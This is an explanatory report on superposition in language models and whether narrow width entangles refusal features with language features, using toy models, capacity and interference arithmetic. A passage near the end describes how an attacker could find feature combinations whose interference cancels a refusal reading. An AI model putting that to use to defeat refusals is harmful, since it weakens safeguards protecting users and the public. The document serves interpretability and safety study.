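# Does limited capacity tie safety behaviour more closely to language ability in small language models?

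## The argument and the terms it depends on

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. After training on a large body of writing, it can continue almost any text, including instructions for making a nerve agent. Most developers therefore train the model further to refuse harmful requests. The same network produces these refusals and handles grammar, negation and other parts of ordinary language. Anyone who wants to strengthen, weaken or repair a model's refusals without disturbing its language ability needs to know how far the two can be separated.

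A model's size may affect how closely its safety behaviour is tied to its language ability. A language model represents each piece of text as a list of numbers at every layer, and the length of that list is the model's width. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives 768 to 8,192 as the typical range. If a model from each end of that range is trained to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, the small one has less than a tenth of the width but still has to parse the same sentences. One argument is that the small model must therefore use the same space for refusing as for language, which makes the two harder to separate than in the large model. The opposing view is that the large model fills its extra space with more information and ends up just as crowded.

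### Features, neurons and dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Researchers have not agreed on a much stricter definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three working definitions without choosing one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use the word only for units that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

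For measurement, the usual model of a feature is geometric. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations (the numbers that the network computes for a given input), and the feature is strong on an input when the activation vector reaches far along that direction. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors with which a model starts: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction. In symbols, a layer of width m with d features holds the vector

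h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

where fᵢ is the value of feature i on this input and wᵢ, itself a list of m numbers, is its direction. Researchers call this picture the linear representation hypothesis.

Neurons and dimensions are easy to confuse. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. "Width" usually means the length of that vector. Each layer also contains a block of units called neurons, whose values pass one at a time through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the function acts on each neuron separately, the axes of that space are special, and a feature may line up with one of them. The axes of a word embedding are not special in this way. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could multiply every embedding by an invertible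 matrix, undo the multiplication in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with different axes. It therefore makes very little sense to ask what the 412th dimension of the residual stream responds to, though the same question is reasonable for a neuron. A small model usually has fewer of both, and the argument applies to either, so m stands for the number of dimensions in whichever layer is under discussion.

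Features also differ in how often they are active. A sparse feature is zero on most inputs. As an example, Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with only a modest public presence, themselves included, whose names presumably appear far less than once in a million tokens (the pieces into which a model cuts text). Core linguistic features, such as those for syntax, negation or sentence position, are active much more often because most inputs involve them. A safety-relevant feature helps a model detect a harmful request or decide to refuse it, and is probably rarely active in everyday text. Detection and refusal can depend on different features. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes separate sets for harm and for refusal in two open chat models, with the harm features acting on the refusal features.

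### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A space of m dimensions has room for at most m directions at right angles to one another. Superposition means that a network represents more than m features by letting their directions overlap. The inner product of two directions measures their overlap. It is 0 when they are perpendicular and, for directions of length 1, reaches 1 or −1 when they lie on the same line. Shi and colleagues count this as superposition only if a single decoder, a procedure for reading feature values back out of h, can recover each feature to within a chosen tolerance.

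Their smallest example has one dimension and two features, each either 0 or 1. The first feature raises the single number h by one and the second lowers it by one, so h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder with a ReLU reads a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second. It goes wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and the decoder detects neither. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 10,000. A network that used the whole dimension for the first feature and dropped the second would be wrong about the second on one input in 100. Sharing causes few errors here because the features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear. A purely linear readout would leave at least half the variance of each feature unexplained, however rare the features became.

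The cost of sharing is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from other active features whose directions overlap with it. If all directions have length 1, projecting h onto wᵢ gives

fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, summed over every other feature j.

Suppose, for illustration, that a refusal direction and a negation direction have an inner product of 0.1. If the negation feature has the value 5 in a sentence, it raises the refusal reading by 0.5, whether or not anyone has asked for something harmful.

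Researchers first proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron active both for images of cats and for images of cars. If features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to serve more than one feature. But the rotation that Shi and colleagues use to motivate their definition shows why a count of polysemantic neurons does not measure crowding.

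Suppose feature A lies along the first of two neurons, in the direction (1, 0), and feature B along the second, in the direction (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees puts A along (0.71, 0.71) and B along (−0.71, 0.71). If f_A and f_B are the values of the features, the first neuron then has the value 0.71 f_A − 0.71 f_B and the second 0.71 f_A + 0.71 f_B. Both neurons are now polysemantic, because each responds to both features. But the features are not in superposition, since there are only two of them in two dimensions and their directions are still perpendicular (the inner product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0). Rotating back recovers both values exactly. A small model with many polysemantic neurons may therefore have too few dimensions for its features, or its features may only lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Telling these cases apart requires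 examining the feature directions.

Nobody knows those directions beforehand in a trained language model, but researchers can estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations of a single layer. Its first half turns the m numbers of an activation vector into a much longer list, nearly all of it zeros. Its second half multiplies each nonzero entry by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original vector. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total activity in the list, which pushes the autoencoder to use only a few directions for each input. The learned directions are candidates for the model's features. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* uses this method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The number of features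 depends partly on the length of the list, which the researcher chooses, and a longer list can split one feature into several narrower ones (feature splitting). Shi and colleagues also caution that the network may not use a direction even if people can describe it well.

### The four steps

The argument that a small model's safety behaviour is more tightly bound to its language ability runs as follows.

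1. A language model needs more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) puts the point in terms of vocabulary: more than fifty thousand tokens, to say nothing of abstract concepts, have to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions.
2. Less width means more overlap. Fifty thousand tokens come to about 65 per dimension at a width of 768, and to about 6 per dimension at a width of 8,192.
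3. The overlap falls between safety-relevant features and core linguistic features in particular.
4. The overlap shows in behaviour, so that changing how a model refuses disturbs its general language ability, and the reverse.

These four claims are separate, and a reader can accept the early ones without accepting the later ones. The arithmetic in step 2 assumes that the number of features stays fixed as the width changes. Even if a narrow model has more overlap in total, that overlap could be among features for obscure surnames and rare minerals and not involve the refusal directions, in which case step 3 fails.

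Step 4 needs its own evidence. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) study steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a chosen direction. They hypothesise that superposition may be why steering one behaviour shifts others. To establish this, they say, a researcher would have to isolate the overlapping components behind each side effect and show that the steering direction acts on them. Step 4 also requires evidence that the overlap and its effects on behaviour are greater in small models than in large ones.

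People who hold the opposing view dispute step 2. They argue that a wider model trained on the same text has plenty left to represent, because many people, places and turns of phrase appear in that text only a few times. If the number of features rises in proportion to width, the number per dimension stays the same. At an invented rate of twenty features per dimension, the model of width 768 would hold about 15,000 features and the model of width 8,192 about 164,000, and by this count neither would be more crowded.

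Geometry allows even faster growth, because the number of directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its width if a small fixed deviation from right angles is tolerated. Guha starts from this result to estimate capacity. Training need not fill the available room, however. A defender of the original argument can reply that useful concepts run out at some point, a possibility that Guha leaves open. Much therefore depends on how fast d rises with m, and on whether the added features crowd the ones that matter for refusal. The opposing view can hold even if safety and language are badly entangled at both model sizes.

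### Geometric and functional entanglement

"Entangled" can mean two things here. One is geometric entanglement, where the directions of safety-relevant and linguistic features overlap more than chance would produce at the model's width. Some overlap is expected by chance because two random directions are almost never exactly perpendicular. Their squared inner product averages 1/m at width m, so a typical overlap is about 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.011 at 8,192. A small model will therefore tend to show larger overlaps between any two features, even if nothing in particular ties refusal to grammar.

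Safety behaviour and general language ability are functionally entangled when changing one also changes the other. Researchers can measure this without knowing any feature directions, by intervening on one behaviour and testing the others before and after. Siu and colleagues steer one safety behaviour, record how far the score moves on each dataset that doesn't test that behaviour, and take the root mean square of the shifts. If three scores moved by 3, 4 and 0 percentage points, the result would be about 2.9. They use "entanglement" more broadly than this report does, since most of their datasets test other safety-related behaviours, such as bias or sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user), and only their reasoning tests come close to measuring general ability.

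Neither kind of entanglement implies the other. In the earlier example, the refusal and negation directions have an inner product of 0.1. Deleting the refusal direction from the activations removes only 1% of the negation direction's squared length, which may be too little to affect the output. The nonlinear functions in later layers can also filter out weak interference before it does harm. The two directions can therefore overlap without the edit damaging the model's language ability.

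Conversely, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) note in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. Later layers combine information that earlier layers represent separately. For example, if a user asks how not to produce chlorine gas while cleaning a bathroom, a model has to register the "not" to answer instead of refusing. Damaging its negation feature will therefore change its refusals, even if the negation and refusal directions are perpendicular and the model has spare capacity. The link exists because judging a request requires understanding the sentence, so a model ten times as wide would depend on negation in the same way.

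## Which features share a dimension and which are dropped

Step 3 of the argument is that when a small model runs short of dimensions, its safety-relevant features overlap specifically with its core linguistic features. This is hard to check in a trained language model because nobody has a full list of its features. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using a network small enough that they could choose the features themselves. They set how often each feature was active and how much it mattered, then looked at where it ended up after training.

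### The toy model

The input is a list of d feature values. Each value is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network combines these values into a vector h of m numbers, using the earlier formula for a layer with m smaller than d. It then tries to rebuild each value:

f′ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

To read feature i, the network projects h onto that feature's own direction, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias) and sets any negative result to zero. Training adjusts the directions and biases to reduce the loss, which is the average over inputs of

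Σ Iᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ is a weight the experimenter picks. An error on a feature of importance 10 counts ten times as much as the same error on a feature of importance 1. In a language model, the nearest equivalent is how much a feature helps predict the next word.

Without the ReLU, the network represents each of the m most important features in its own dimension and drops the others, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the two most important ones lay at right angles and the other three were dropped. At 80% sparsity, the network represented the four most important features as two opposite pairs, each pair on one line, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂. At 90% sparsity, it represented all five, pointing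 to the corners of a pentagon.

The ReLU lets features share a dimension because it removes negative interference. Suppose that only feature i is active. Any feature whose direction has a negative inner product with wᵢ then gets a reading below zero, which the ReLU correctly sets to zero. A positive inner product leaves a false reading. A negative bias can cancel a small false reading, but it also lowers the true readings. If two features have opposite directions, errors arise only when both are active at once, which seldom happens if they are sparse.

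The results were similar with 20 features in five dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions. As sparsity rose, the less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at higher sparsity. Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results and reported this in comments published alongside the paper.

A feature in this model can have its own dimension, share one, or go unrepresented. Elhage and colleagues mapped when each outcome occurs in a phase diagram, named after the charts that show when water is ice, liquid or steam. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability that each feature is active from 1 down to 0.01. When the features are active most of the time, the more important one gets the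 dimension and the other is not represented. When the features are sparse and not too unequal in importance, they share the dimension. The researchers also calculated the loss of each arrangement, and found that the arrangement with the lowest loss changes abruptly at the boundaries in the diagram.

Every feature in that diagram is equally sparse, whereas a safety feature is probably much rarer than a feature for syntax. Another of their experiments comes closer to this case by varying how often one of five equally important features is active. When each is active on 5% of inputs, the five form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. The other four moved away from the varied feature as it became more frequent and towards it as it became rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others (active on roughly 2% of inputs), the best solution left it out and arranged the other four in two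 opposite pairs. A network with too few dimensions can therefore lose a feature just because it is rare.

### Feature capacity

A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define it as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. If wᵢ is perpendicular to every other direction, only its own term remains in the sum and Cᵢ is 1. In an opposite pair the sum has two equal terms, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2. Each corner of the pentagon has 2/5. A feature that the network doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The refusal and negation directions of the earlier example, with an inner product of 0.1, would each have a capacity of 1/1.01, or about 0.99, if nothing else overlapped them.

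The capacities of all features add up to at most m. Let gᵢ = (wᵢ · w₁, …, wᵢ · w_d) be the vector of feature i's overlaps with all d features. Each wᵢ has only m coordinates, so the vectors gᵢ all lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The i-th entry of gᵢ is |wᵢ|², so Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between gᵢ and eᵢ, the unit vector along the i-th axis. No vector in the subspace is closer in angle to eᵢ than the projection of eᵢ onto the subspace, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of that projection. The squared lengths of all d projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

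The features' capacities therefore add up to at most the number of dimensions. The pentagon reaches this limit, since five times 2/5 is 2. But a feature's capacity does not show which other features share its dimension. A refusal feature with a capacity of 1/2 might share its dimension with negation or with the name of a rare mineral, and only the first case would support step 3. Shi and colleagues add that capacity is purely geometric, so it does not measure how accurately a decoder can read the feature or whether the network uses it.

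### How training divides the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a budget divided among features to minimise loss. At the lowest possible loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't help, so a little more capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if more capacity would still reduce the loss faster than this common rate, and gets nothing if even its first small amount would reduce the loss more slowly.

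They solve the problem exactly for a different toy network, which computes something from its features instead of rebuilding them. The correct output is Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has m neurons, fewer than there are features. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the total of these squares plus a constant. The features are independent and share one distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average loss is then

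(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The first part measures how far the network misjudges the strength of each feature, and the second measures interference. Their relative weight depends on κ, the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature with variance 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most values are zero and a few are large. If a feature is active with probability p and its nonzero values are spread evenly around zero, κ = 1.8/p, so a feature active on 5% of inputs has a kurtosis of 36. The higher the kurtosis, the less interference matters next to leaving a feature out.

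The benefit of a little more capacity for feature i is proportional to the square of

(κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

When κ is above 3, this expression falls as Cᵢ grows, so the first part of a dimension is worth more than the last, and sharing dimensions among several features can help. When κ is 3 or less, the expression doesn't fall, so splitting a dimension gains nothing. Each of the m most important features gets its own dimension, and the rest get none. For the evenly spread values above, κ equals 3 when features are active on 60% of inputs.

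Above the threshold, the expression falls from (κ − 1)vᵢ/2 at zero capacity to vᵢ at full capacity. Let λ be its value for the features that share a dimension. A feature whose importance vᵢ is above λ has its own dimension, and one with (κ − 1)vᵢ/2 below λ is dropped. At a kurtosis of 36, features share a dimension if their importance is between about 6% of λ and λ.

Narrowing the network raises λ, because there is less capacity for the same features. Scherlis and colleagues derive a formula for the case where one feature is more important than the others, which are all equally important. With five features and a kurtosis of 36, that feature must be 1.9 times as important as the others to keep its own dimension in a network of width 3, 3.4 times at width 2, and 17.5 times at width 1. This gives the original argument some support, since limited capacity can make even an important feature share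 a dimension.

Whatever the kurtosis, a feature gets its own dimension if it is (d − 1)/(m − 1) times as important as the others. With the fifty thousand token features of step 2, that is 65 times at a width of 768 and 6 times at 8,192. A core linguistic feature is active thousands of times as often as the name of a rare mineral and might well exceed even the higher threshold, but frequency can't stand in for importance here because the model gives every feature the same distribution. Scherlis and colleagues also ran the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues with six features in three dimensions. In that model, a feature could still share a dimension when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. It was as sparse as the others, so it and the feature it shared with were seldom active on the same input. A syntax feature is active on most inputs, so it would be active nearly every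 time the other feature was.

### A rare safety feature and a common language feature

The earlier two-feature example from Shi and colleagues, h = f₁ − f₂, shows why it matters how often features are active together. If each on/off feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, both are active with probability p². The decoder then misses both, so the average total error is 2p². If the first feature gets the dimension and the second is dropped, the average error is p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half.

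The features in this example are equally frequent. The extension to unequal frequencies below is this report's own arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose one feature is a rare safety feature and the other is a common language feature. If they share a dimension, the model gets both wrong whenever both are active, so the expected error is 2 × P(both). If the model drops the safety feature, the expected error is P(safety). Sharing is better only if 2 × P(both) < P(safety), which means the language feature is active on fewer than half of the inputs on which the safety feature is active.

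This comparison depends on how often the language feature is active when the safety feature is, not on how common it is in general. A feature for "the user is asking for instructions" might be active on 10% of all text but on 90% of harmful requests. It would be a poor choice to share a dimension with a feature that detects harmful requests, because the two would cancel almost every time the safety feature was needed.

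The table adds a third feature, for a rare mineral. The safety and mineral features are each active on one input in a thousand, and the language feature is active on 80%. The three features are independent and equally important. The column for on/off values is based on the losses above. In the column for graded values, an active feature can take any value from 0 to 1, as in the model of Elhage and colleagues. Features that share a dimension do so in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the model reads a dropped feature as zero.

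| Width | Arrangement | Squared error per million inputs, on/off values | Squared error per million inputs, graded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Language alone; safety and mineral share | 2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Mineral alone; safety and language share | 1,600 | 267 |
| 2 | Language alone; mineral alone; safety dropped | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1 | Language alone; safety and mineral dropped | 2,000 | 667 |
| 1 | Safety and language share; mineral dropped | 2,600 | 600 |
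| 1 | Safety and mineral share; language dropped | 800,002 | 266,667 |

At width 2, loss is lowest when the safety feature shares a dimension with the mineral feature. Sharing with the language feature instead produces 800 times as much loss in both columns, because the language feature is active 800 times as often as the mineral feature. At width 1, the safety and mineral features can no longer share a dimension separate from the language feature. With on/off values, loss is then lowest when the model drops both rare features and represents only the language feature.

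With graded values, sharing with the language feature is slightly better than dropping, because a collision no longer destroys both readings. If the language feature is 0.9 and the safety feature is 0.2, h is 0.7 and the decoder returns 0.7 for language and 0 for safety, each off by only 0.2. The preference for a rare partner is therefore much firmer than the preference for dropping a feature over sharing it with a common one.

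Importance can tip that balance either way. Write I_s and I_l for the importance of the safety and language features. With on/off values, sharing costs (I_s + I_l) × P(both) and dropping the safety feature costs I_s × P(safety), so sharing is better if

P(both)/P(safety) < I_s/(I_s + I_l)

If a language feature is active on 80% of inputs, the safety feature must be more than four times as important for sharing a dimension to be better than dropping the safety feature. With graded values, the right-hand side of the condition doubles, and dropping the safety feature is better once the language feature is more than 1.5 times as important. With on/off values, the language feature is dropped instead when the safety feature is about 200 times as important, provided that the network replaces the missing language feature with its average.

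This comparison covers only a few fixed codes, and training can find others. Shi and colleagues note that a decoder does better if it outputs a dropped feature's average instead of zero. For the safety feature, this only reduces errors from 1,000 to 999 per million inputs, but it reduces the language feature's on/off error from 800,000 to 160,000. A feature that was always on would need no room, since a constant could replace it. The calculation therefore applies to language features that are common but vary from one input to the next.

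In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind worked out the exact loss for two features in one dimension without biases. The best weights often resemble one of the fixed codes but can differ from it in size. When both features are important and active most of the time, he also found a solution in which they point the same way, each with a weight of about 0.71. The network then represents something like their sum and can't separate them, even though the features are independent.

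For step 3, the toy models suggest that, as a network narrows, rare features first share dimensions with other rare features. If that doesn't free enough room, the network drops some of them, or makes them share with common features if they matter enough. Sharing with features that are nearly always active becomes worthwhile last. A shortage of dimensions is therefore a weak reason to expect refusal to overlap with grammar in particular.

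Dropped features can also explain weak safety behaviour in a small model. For example, a small model with no feature for the ingredients of nerve agents will answer some requests that a larger model refuses. The missing feature has no direction, so it can't overlap with language features, though an observer might attribute the model's behaviour to such an overlap. Adding the feature later might create one.

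### What could change the order in a real model

Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to carry over to real networks but are much less certain that its geometry will. Several things could lead a safety feature and a language feature to share a dimension in a language model, even though such sharing increases the loss in the toy models.

The safety feature may be common and important during training. Harmful requests are scarce in ordinary text, but developers can make them a large share of the examples in safety training and penalise each wrong answer heavily. Both changes increase the training loss from dropping the feature. Higher frequency alone doesn't make the language feature better suited to sharing a dimension with the safety feature, because the two still interfere on the same fraction of harmful requests. Higher importance can, once it passes the threshold above, but it can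 also give the safety feature its own dimension, which would separate it from language entirely.

Safety training also starts from a network whose directions are already in use, whereas the calculations above optimise the arrangement from scratch. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent, the step-by-step method by which networks learn, has trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another. McGrath adds that near a phase boundary the best solution can be harder to reach than a worse one. A refusal feature learned late may therefore end up in a direction that overlaps with language, because the better arrangement would require many other features to move. Features can also share a dimension because they tend to be active together, or by chance at initialisation, and neither cause depends on limited capacity.

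Sharing a neuron need not hurt both features equally. In a related toy network that computes absolute values, Elhage and colleagues found neurons with input weights of 2 for one feature and −0.5 for another, and corresponding output weights of 0.5 and 2. Both features come out at their proper strength, but the first leaks into the second at four times its value, while the second leaks into the first at only a quarter. Another neuron then suppresses the larger leak. If the first feature were a language feature and the second a safety feature, the network could share the neuron between them with little harm to its language ability. The safety feature would receive most of the interference, and how accurately it could be read would depend on the neuron that suppresses the leak.

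## How overlap between features changes with width

At the widths of real language models, the number of features per dimension is a poor measure of how much features interfere with one another. Both sides of the dispute over step 2, the claim that less width means more overlap, still use it to measure crowding.

The calculations below assume that each feature's direction is equally likely to point anywhere in the space, independently of the others. Trained directions are not random, but this assumption isolates the effect of width. Calculated numbers without a named source are this report's own.

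### The overlap of two random directions

Take two random vectors u and v of length 1 in m dimensions. Rotating the whole space doesn't change their inner product, so one can turn it until u lies along the first axis. The inner product u · v is then just the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's m coordinates add up to 1, because v has length 1. No axis is special, so all m squares have the same average, which must be 1/m. Therefore

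average of (u · v)² = 1/m

and a typical overlap is the square root of this, 1/√m. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely. In a space of hundreds of dimensions they closely follow a normal distribution, so about 95% of random pairs have an overlap between −2/√m and 2/√m. Going from a width of 512 to 4,096 multiplies m by eight and so divides the typical overlap by √8, or about 2.8.

### The smallest overlap that any arrangement allows

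Training might find a better arrangement than chance. The Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, limits how much better it can be. For d directions of length 1 in fewer than d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two satisfies

max |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

Shi and colleagues derive this lower bound from the eigenvalues of the table of inner products, but it can also be derived from coordinates. For each pair of axes a and b, let S_ab be the sum, over all d directions, of the a-th coordinate times the b-th. Multiplying out shows that the sum of S_ab² over every pair of axes equals the sum of squared inner products over every pair of directions. The m totals S_aa add up to d, because every direction has length 1. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, here to d/m, so the squares of the S_aa add up to at least m(d/m)²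 = d²/m. The other squares can't be negative, so the sum of squared inner products is also at least d²/m.

Each direction's inner product with itself is 1, so these terms contribute d to that sum. The d(d − 1) ordered pairs of different features contribute at least the remaining d(d − m)/m, so their average squared overlap is at least (d − m)/(m(d − 1)). The largest squared overlap is at least the average, and taking the square root gives the bound.

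For 100,000 features, the bound is about 0.044 at width 512 and 0.0153 at width 4,096. Increasing the number of features to a million at width 4,096 raises the bound by only 2%, to about 0.0156, and it never exceeds 1/√m, where m is the width. The number of features matters mainly when it is close to the width. With 5,000 features at width 4,096, for example, the bound is only 0.007.

The average squared overlap between random directions is close to the minimum possible. With 100,000 features at width 512, it is only 0.5% above that minimum. Training can therefore barely reduce the average overlap at that width, though it can still affect which pairs overlap more than others. A network could keep the overlap between refusal and grammar very small if other pairs overlapped slightly more, so the bound doesn't support step 3.

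Individual pairs of features can overlap much more than the average pair. With 100,000 features in random directions, a feature's overlap with its nearest neighbour is about 0.20 at width 512 and 0.07 at width 4,096. Increasing the number of features to a million at width 4,096 raises this overlap to only 0.08. Raising it to 0.20 at that width would take more than 10³⁵ features.

Feature capacity is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. For random directions, it is roughly the number of dimensions divided by the number of features when features far outnumber dimensions. This gives 0.005 for 100,000 features at width 512 and 0.004 for a million features at width 4,096. By this measure the wider model is slightly more crowded, although any two of its features typically overlap only about a third as much. Capacity adds up a feature's overlaps with all the others, whether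 or not they are ever active at the same time, but only those active on the current input disturb a reading of the feature.

### Interference on one reading

Reading feature i along its own direction gives fᵢ plus the interference, Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ. Suppose that k other features are active, each with the value 1. The interference is then the sum of k overlaps. Squaring that sum gives k squared overlaps, which average 1/m each, and products of two different overlaps, which average zero because the directions are independent. The average squared interference is therefore k/m, and

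typical interference = √(k/m)

The total number of features, d, does not appear in this formula.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, use a more general formula. They multiply the number of active features by the average square of the features' values and by the average squared overlap, which they set to the Welch minimum. Because the values are squared, the negation feature in the earlier example, with a value of 5, adds as much to the average squared interference as 25 features with a value of 1.

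The table compares the two widths. Its last column gives the expected number of inactive features with readings above 0.5, the midpoint between absent (0) and present (1), assuming interference follows a normal distribution.

| Width | Features | Active at once | Welch bound | Typical interference | False readings per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.044 | 0.31 | about 5,500 |
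| 4,096 | 100,000 | 50 | 0.015 | 0.11 | 0.3 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 400 | 0.016 | 0.31 | about 55,000 |

For a single refusal feature, interference of 0.31 means that about 5.5% of harmless inputs produce a reading above 0.5. At 0.11, about three in a million do. A real network can apply a negative bias or combine several readings instead of relying on such a simple threshold, so these rates help compare widths but don't predict how often a model refuses.

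From the second row to the third, the number of features increases tenfold and the interference stays the same. From the third to the fourth, the number of active features increases eightfold, and the wide model's interference returns to the narrow model's level.

### Features that exist and features that are active

The dispute over step 2 is therefore mainly about how many features are active at once (k), and much less about how many exist. A wider model loses its advantage only if k rises in proportion to its width.

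In the earlier illustration of the opposing view, models of width 768 and 8,192 each had twenty features per dimension. If 50 features are active on a typical input in both models, typical interference falls from 0.26 in the narrower model to 0.08 in the wider one, even though the number of features per dimension is the same. If instead the same fraction of features is active in both, as the opposing view requires, the number of active features rises from 50 to about 530 and interference stays at 0.26.

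Which case applies depends on what the added features represent. The average number of active features, k, is the sum of each feature's probability of being active. If a wider model adds 900,000 features for obscure surnames and rare minerals, each active on one input in a million, k rises by only 0.9. If instead a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies roughly are, extending the list from 100,000 to a million features raises k from 50 to about 60, and interference at width 4,096 from 0.11 to 0.12.

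A defender of the opposing view can reply that a wider model might also represent common text in more detail. Where a small model has one active feature for "chemical", a large one might have separate features for bleach, toxicity, household products and laboratory language, all active on the same question about cleaning a bathroom. Adding features like these would raise k much faster than adding features for rare surnames. A later section covers counts of features in larger models, but those counts bear on this question only if we also know how often the added features are active.

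### How much width the active features need

The number of features matters in one way, because having more features means more readings can go wrong, as the last column of the table shows. Keeping them all accurate takes a little extra width.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, calculates how much width is enough when the directions are random. For any set of k active features chosen beforehand, with values no larger than 1 and no other noise, all d readings are within ε of their true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

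m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

For an error of at most 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, a width of about 6,700 is enough when 50 out of 100,000 features are active. With 50 active out of a million, about 7,600 is enough, which is 14% more. With 400 active out of 100,000, the figure is about 54,000, eight times the first figure. The formula is conservative, so a narrower layer may also work. Vompa simulated random directions at widths of 64 to 512, with 40,000 trials per setting, and found that a normal approximation predicts the failure rate closely when failures are rare.

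This guarantee covers typical combinations of features. Shi and colleagues report that guaranteeing that one fixed linear readout works for every possible combination requires the width to grow almost as fast as the square of k. For example, suppose feature directions are random and an input activates the 50 features, out of 100,000, that overlap most strongly with a refusal direction. Their overlaps would all have the same sign, so the interference would add up to about 8 at width 512 and 2.8 at width 4,096, instead of the typical 0.31 and 0.11. If the overlaps had the opposite sign, the interference could cancel a true refusal reading of 1 several times over.

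Ordinary text seldom produces such a combination, but an attacker could look for one. Elhage and colleagues constructed such perturbations for their toy model, each at most a tenth the size of an average input. As superposition formed, the model became more than three times as vulnerable to them. Greater width reduces worst-case interference by the same factor as typical interference, but may still leave enough for an attack to succeed.

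These guarantees give the width a layer needs to represent every feature, but training can also drop features. Guo and colleagues studied this in the toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which an average of 50 were active per input. In their narrow networks, training still split the features into two groups, one represented by directions of appreciable length and the other with directions close to zero. As width increased, the represented group grew until it included every feature.

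They call the width at which this happens the critical width, and find that it grows roughly as k log(d/k), where d is the total number of features and k is the number active. By this formula, increasing the total from 100,000 to a million while keeping 50 active raises the critical width by about 30%. Increasing the number active from 50 to 400, with the total fixed at 100,000, raises it almost sixfold.

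Below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from features the network leaves out. It rises in proportion to k and depends only weakly on width. Well above the critical width, the loss comes from interference and grows roughly as k²/m, so the loss per active feature depends on k/m, as interference does.

A network that is too narrow drops some features instead of continuing to pack them more tightly. Guo and colleagues found that the number of represented features per dimension peaks around the critical width, so a much narrower network represents fewer features per dimension as well as fewer in total. When some features are more frequent than others, the network represents the frequent ones first and needs more width to represent every feature. The formula √(k/m) overstates interference if k includes features that a narrow model has dropped.

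### Measurements on language models

Liu, Liu and Gore, two of whom also worked on the study of critical width, compared the predicted fall in overlap with measurements on trained language models. Their paper, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), tries to explain why larger models predict text better. They started with the toy model, where they controlled superposition through weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks every weight a little at each step. Negative weight decay makes the weights grow instead.

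With positive weight decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, with little overlap, and dropped the rest. In this weak regime, the loss depended on how often the dropped features occurred. With negative weight decay, the network represented all features with overlapping directions (the strong regime), and the average squared overlap fell as 1/m, where m is the network's width.

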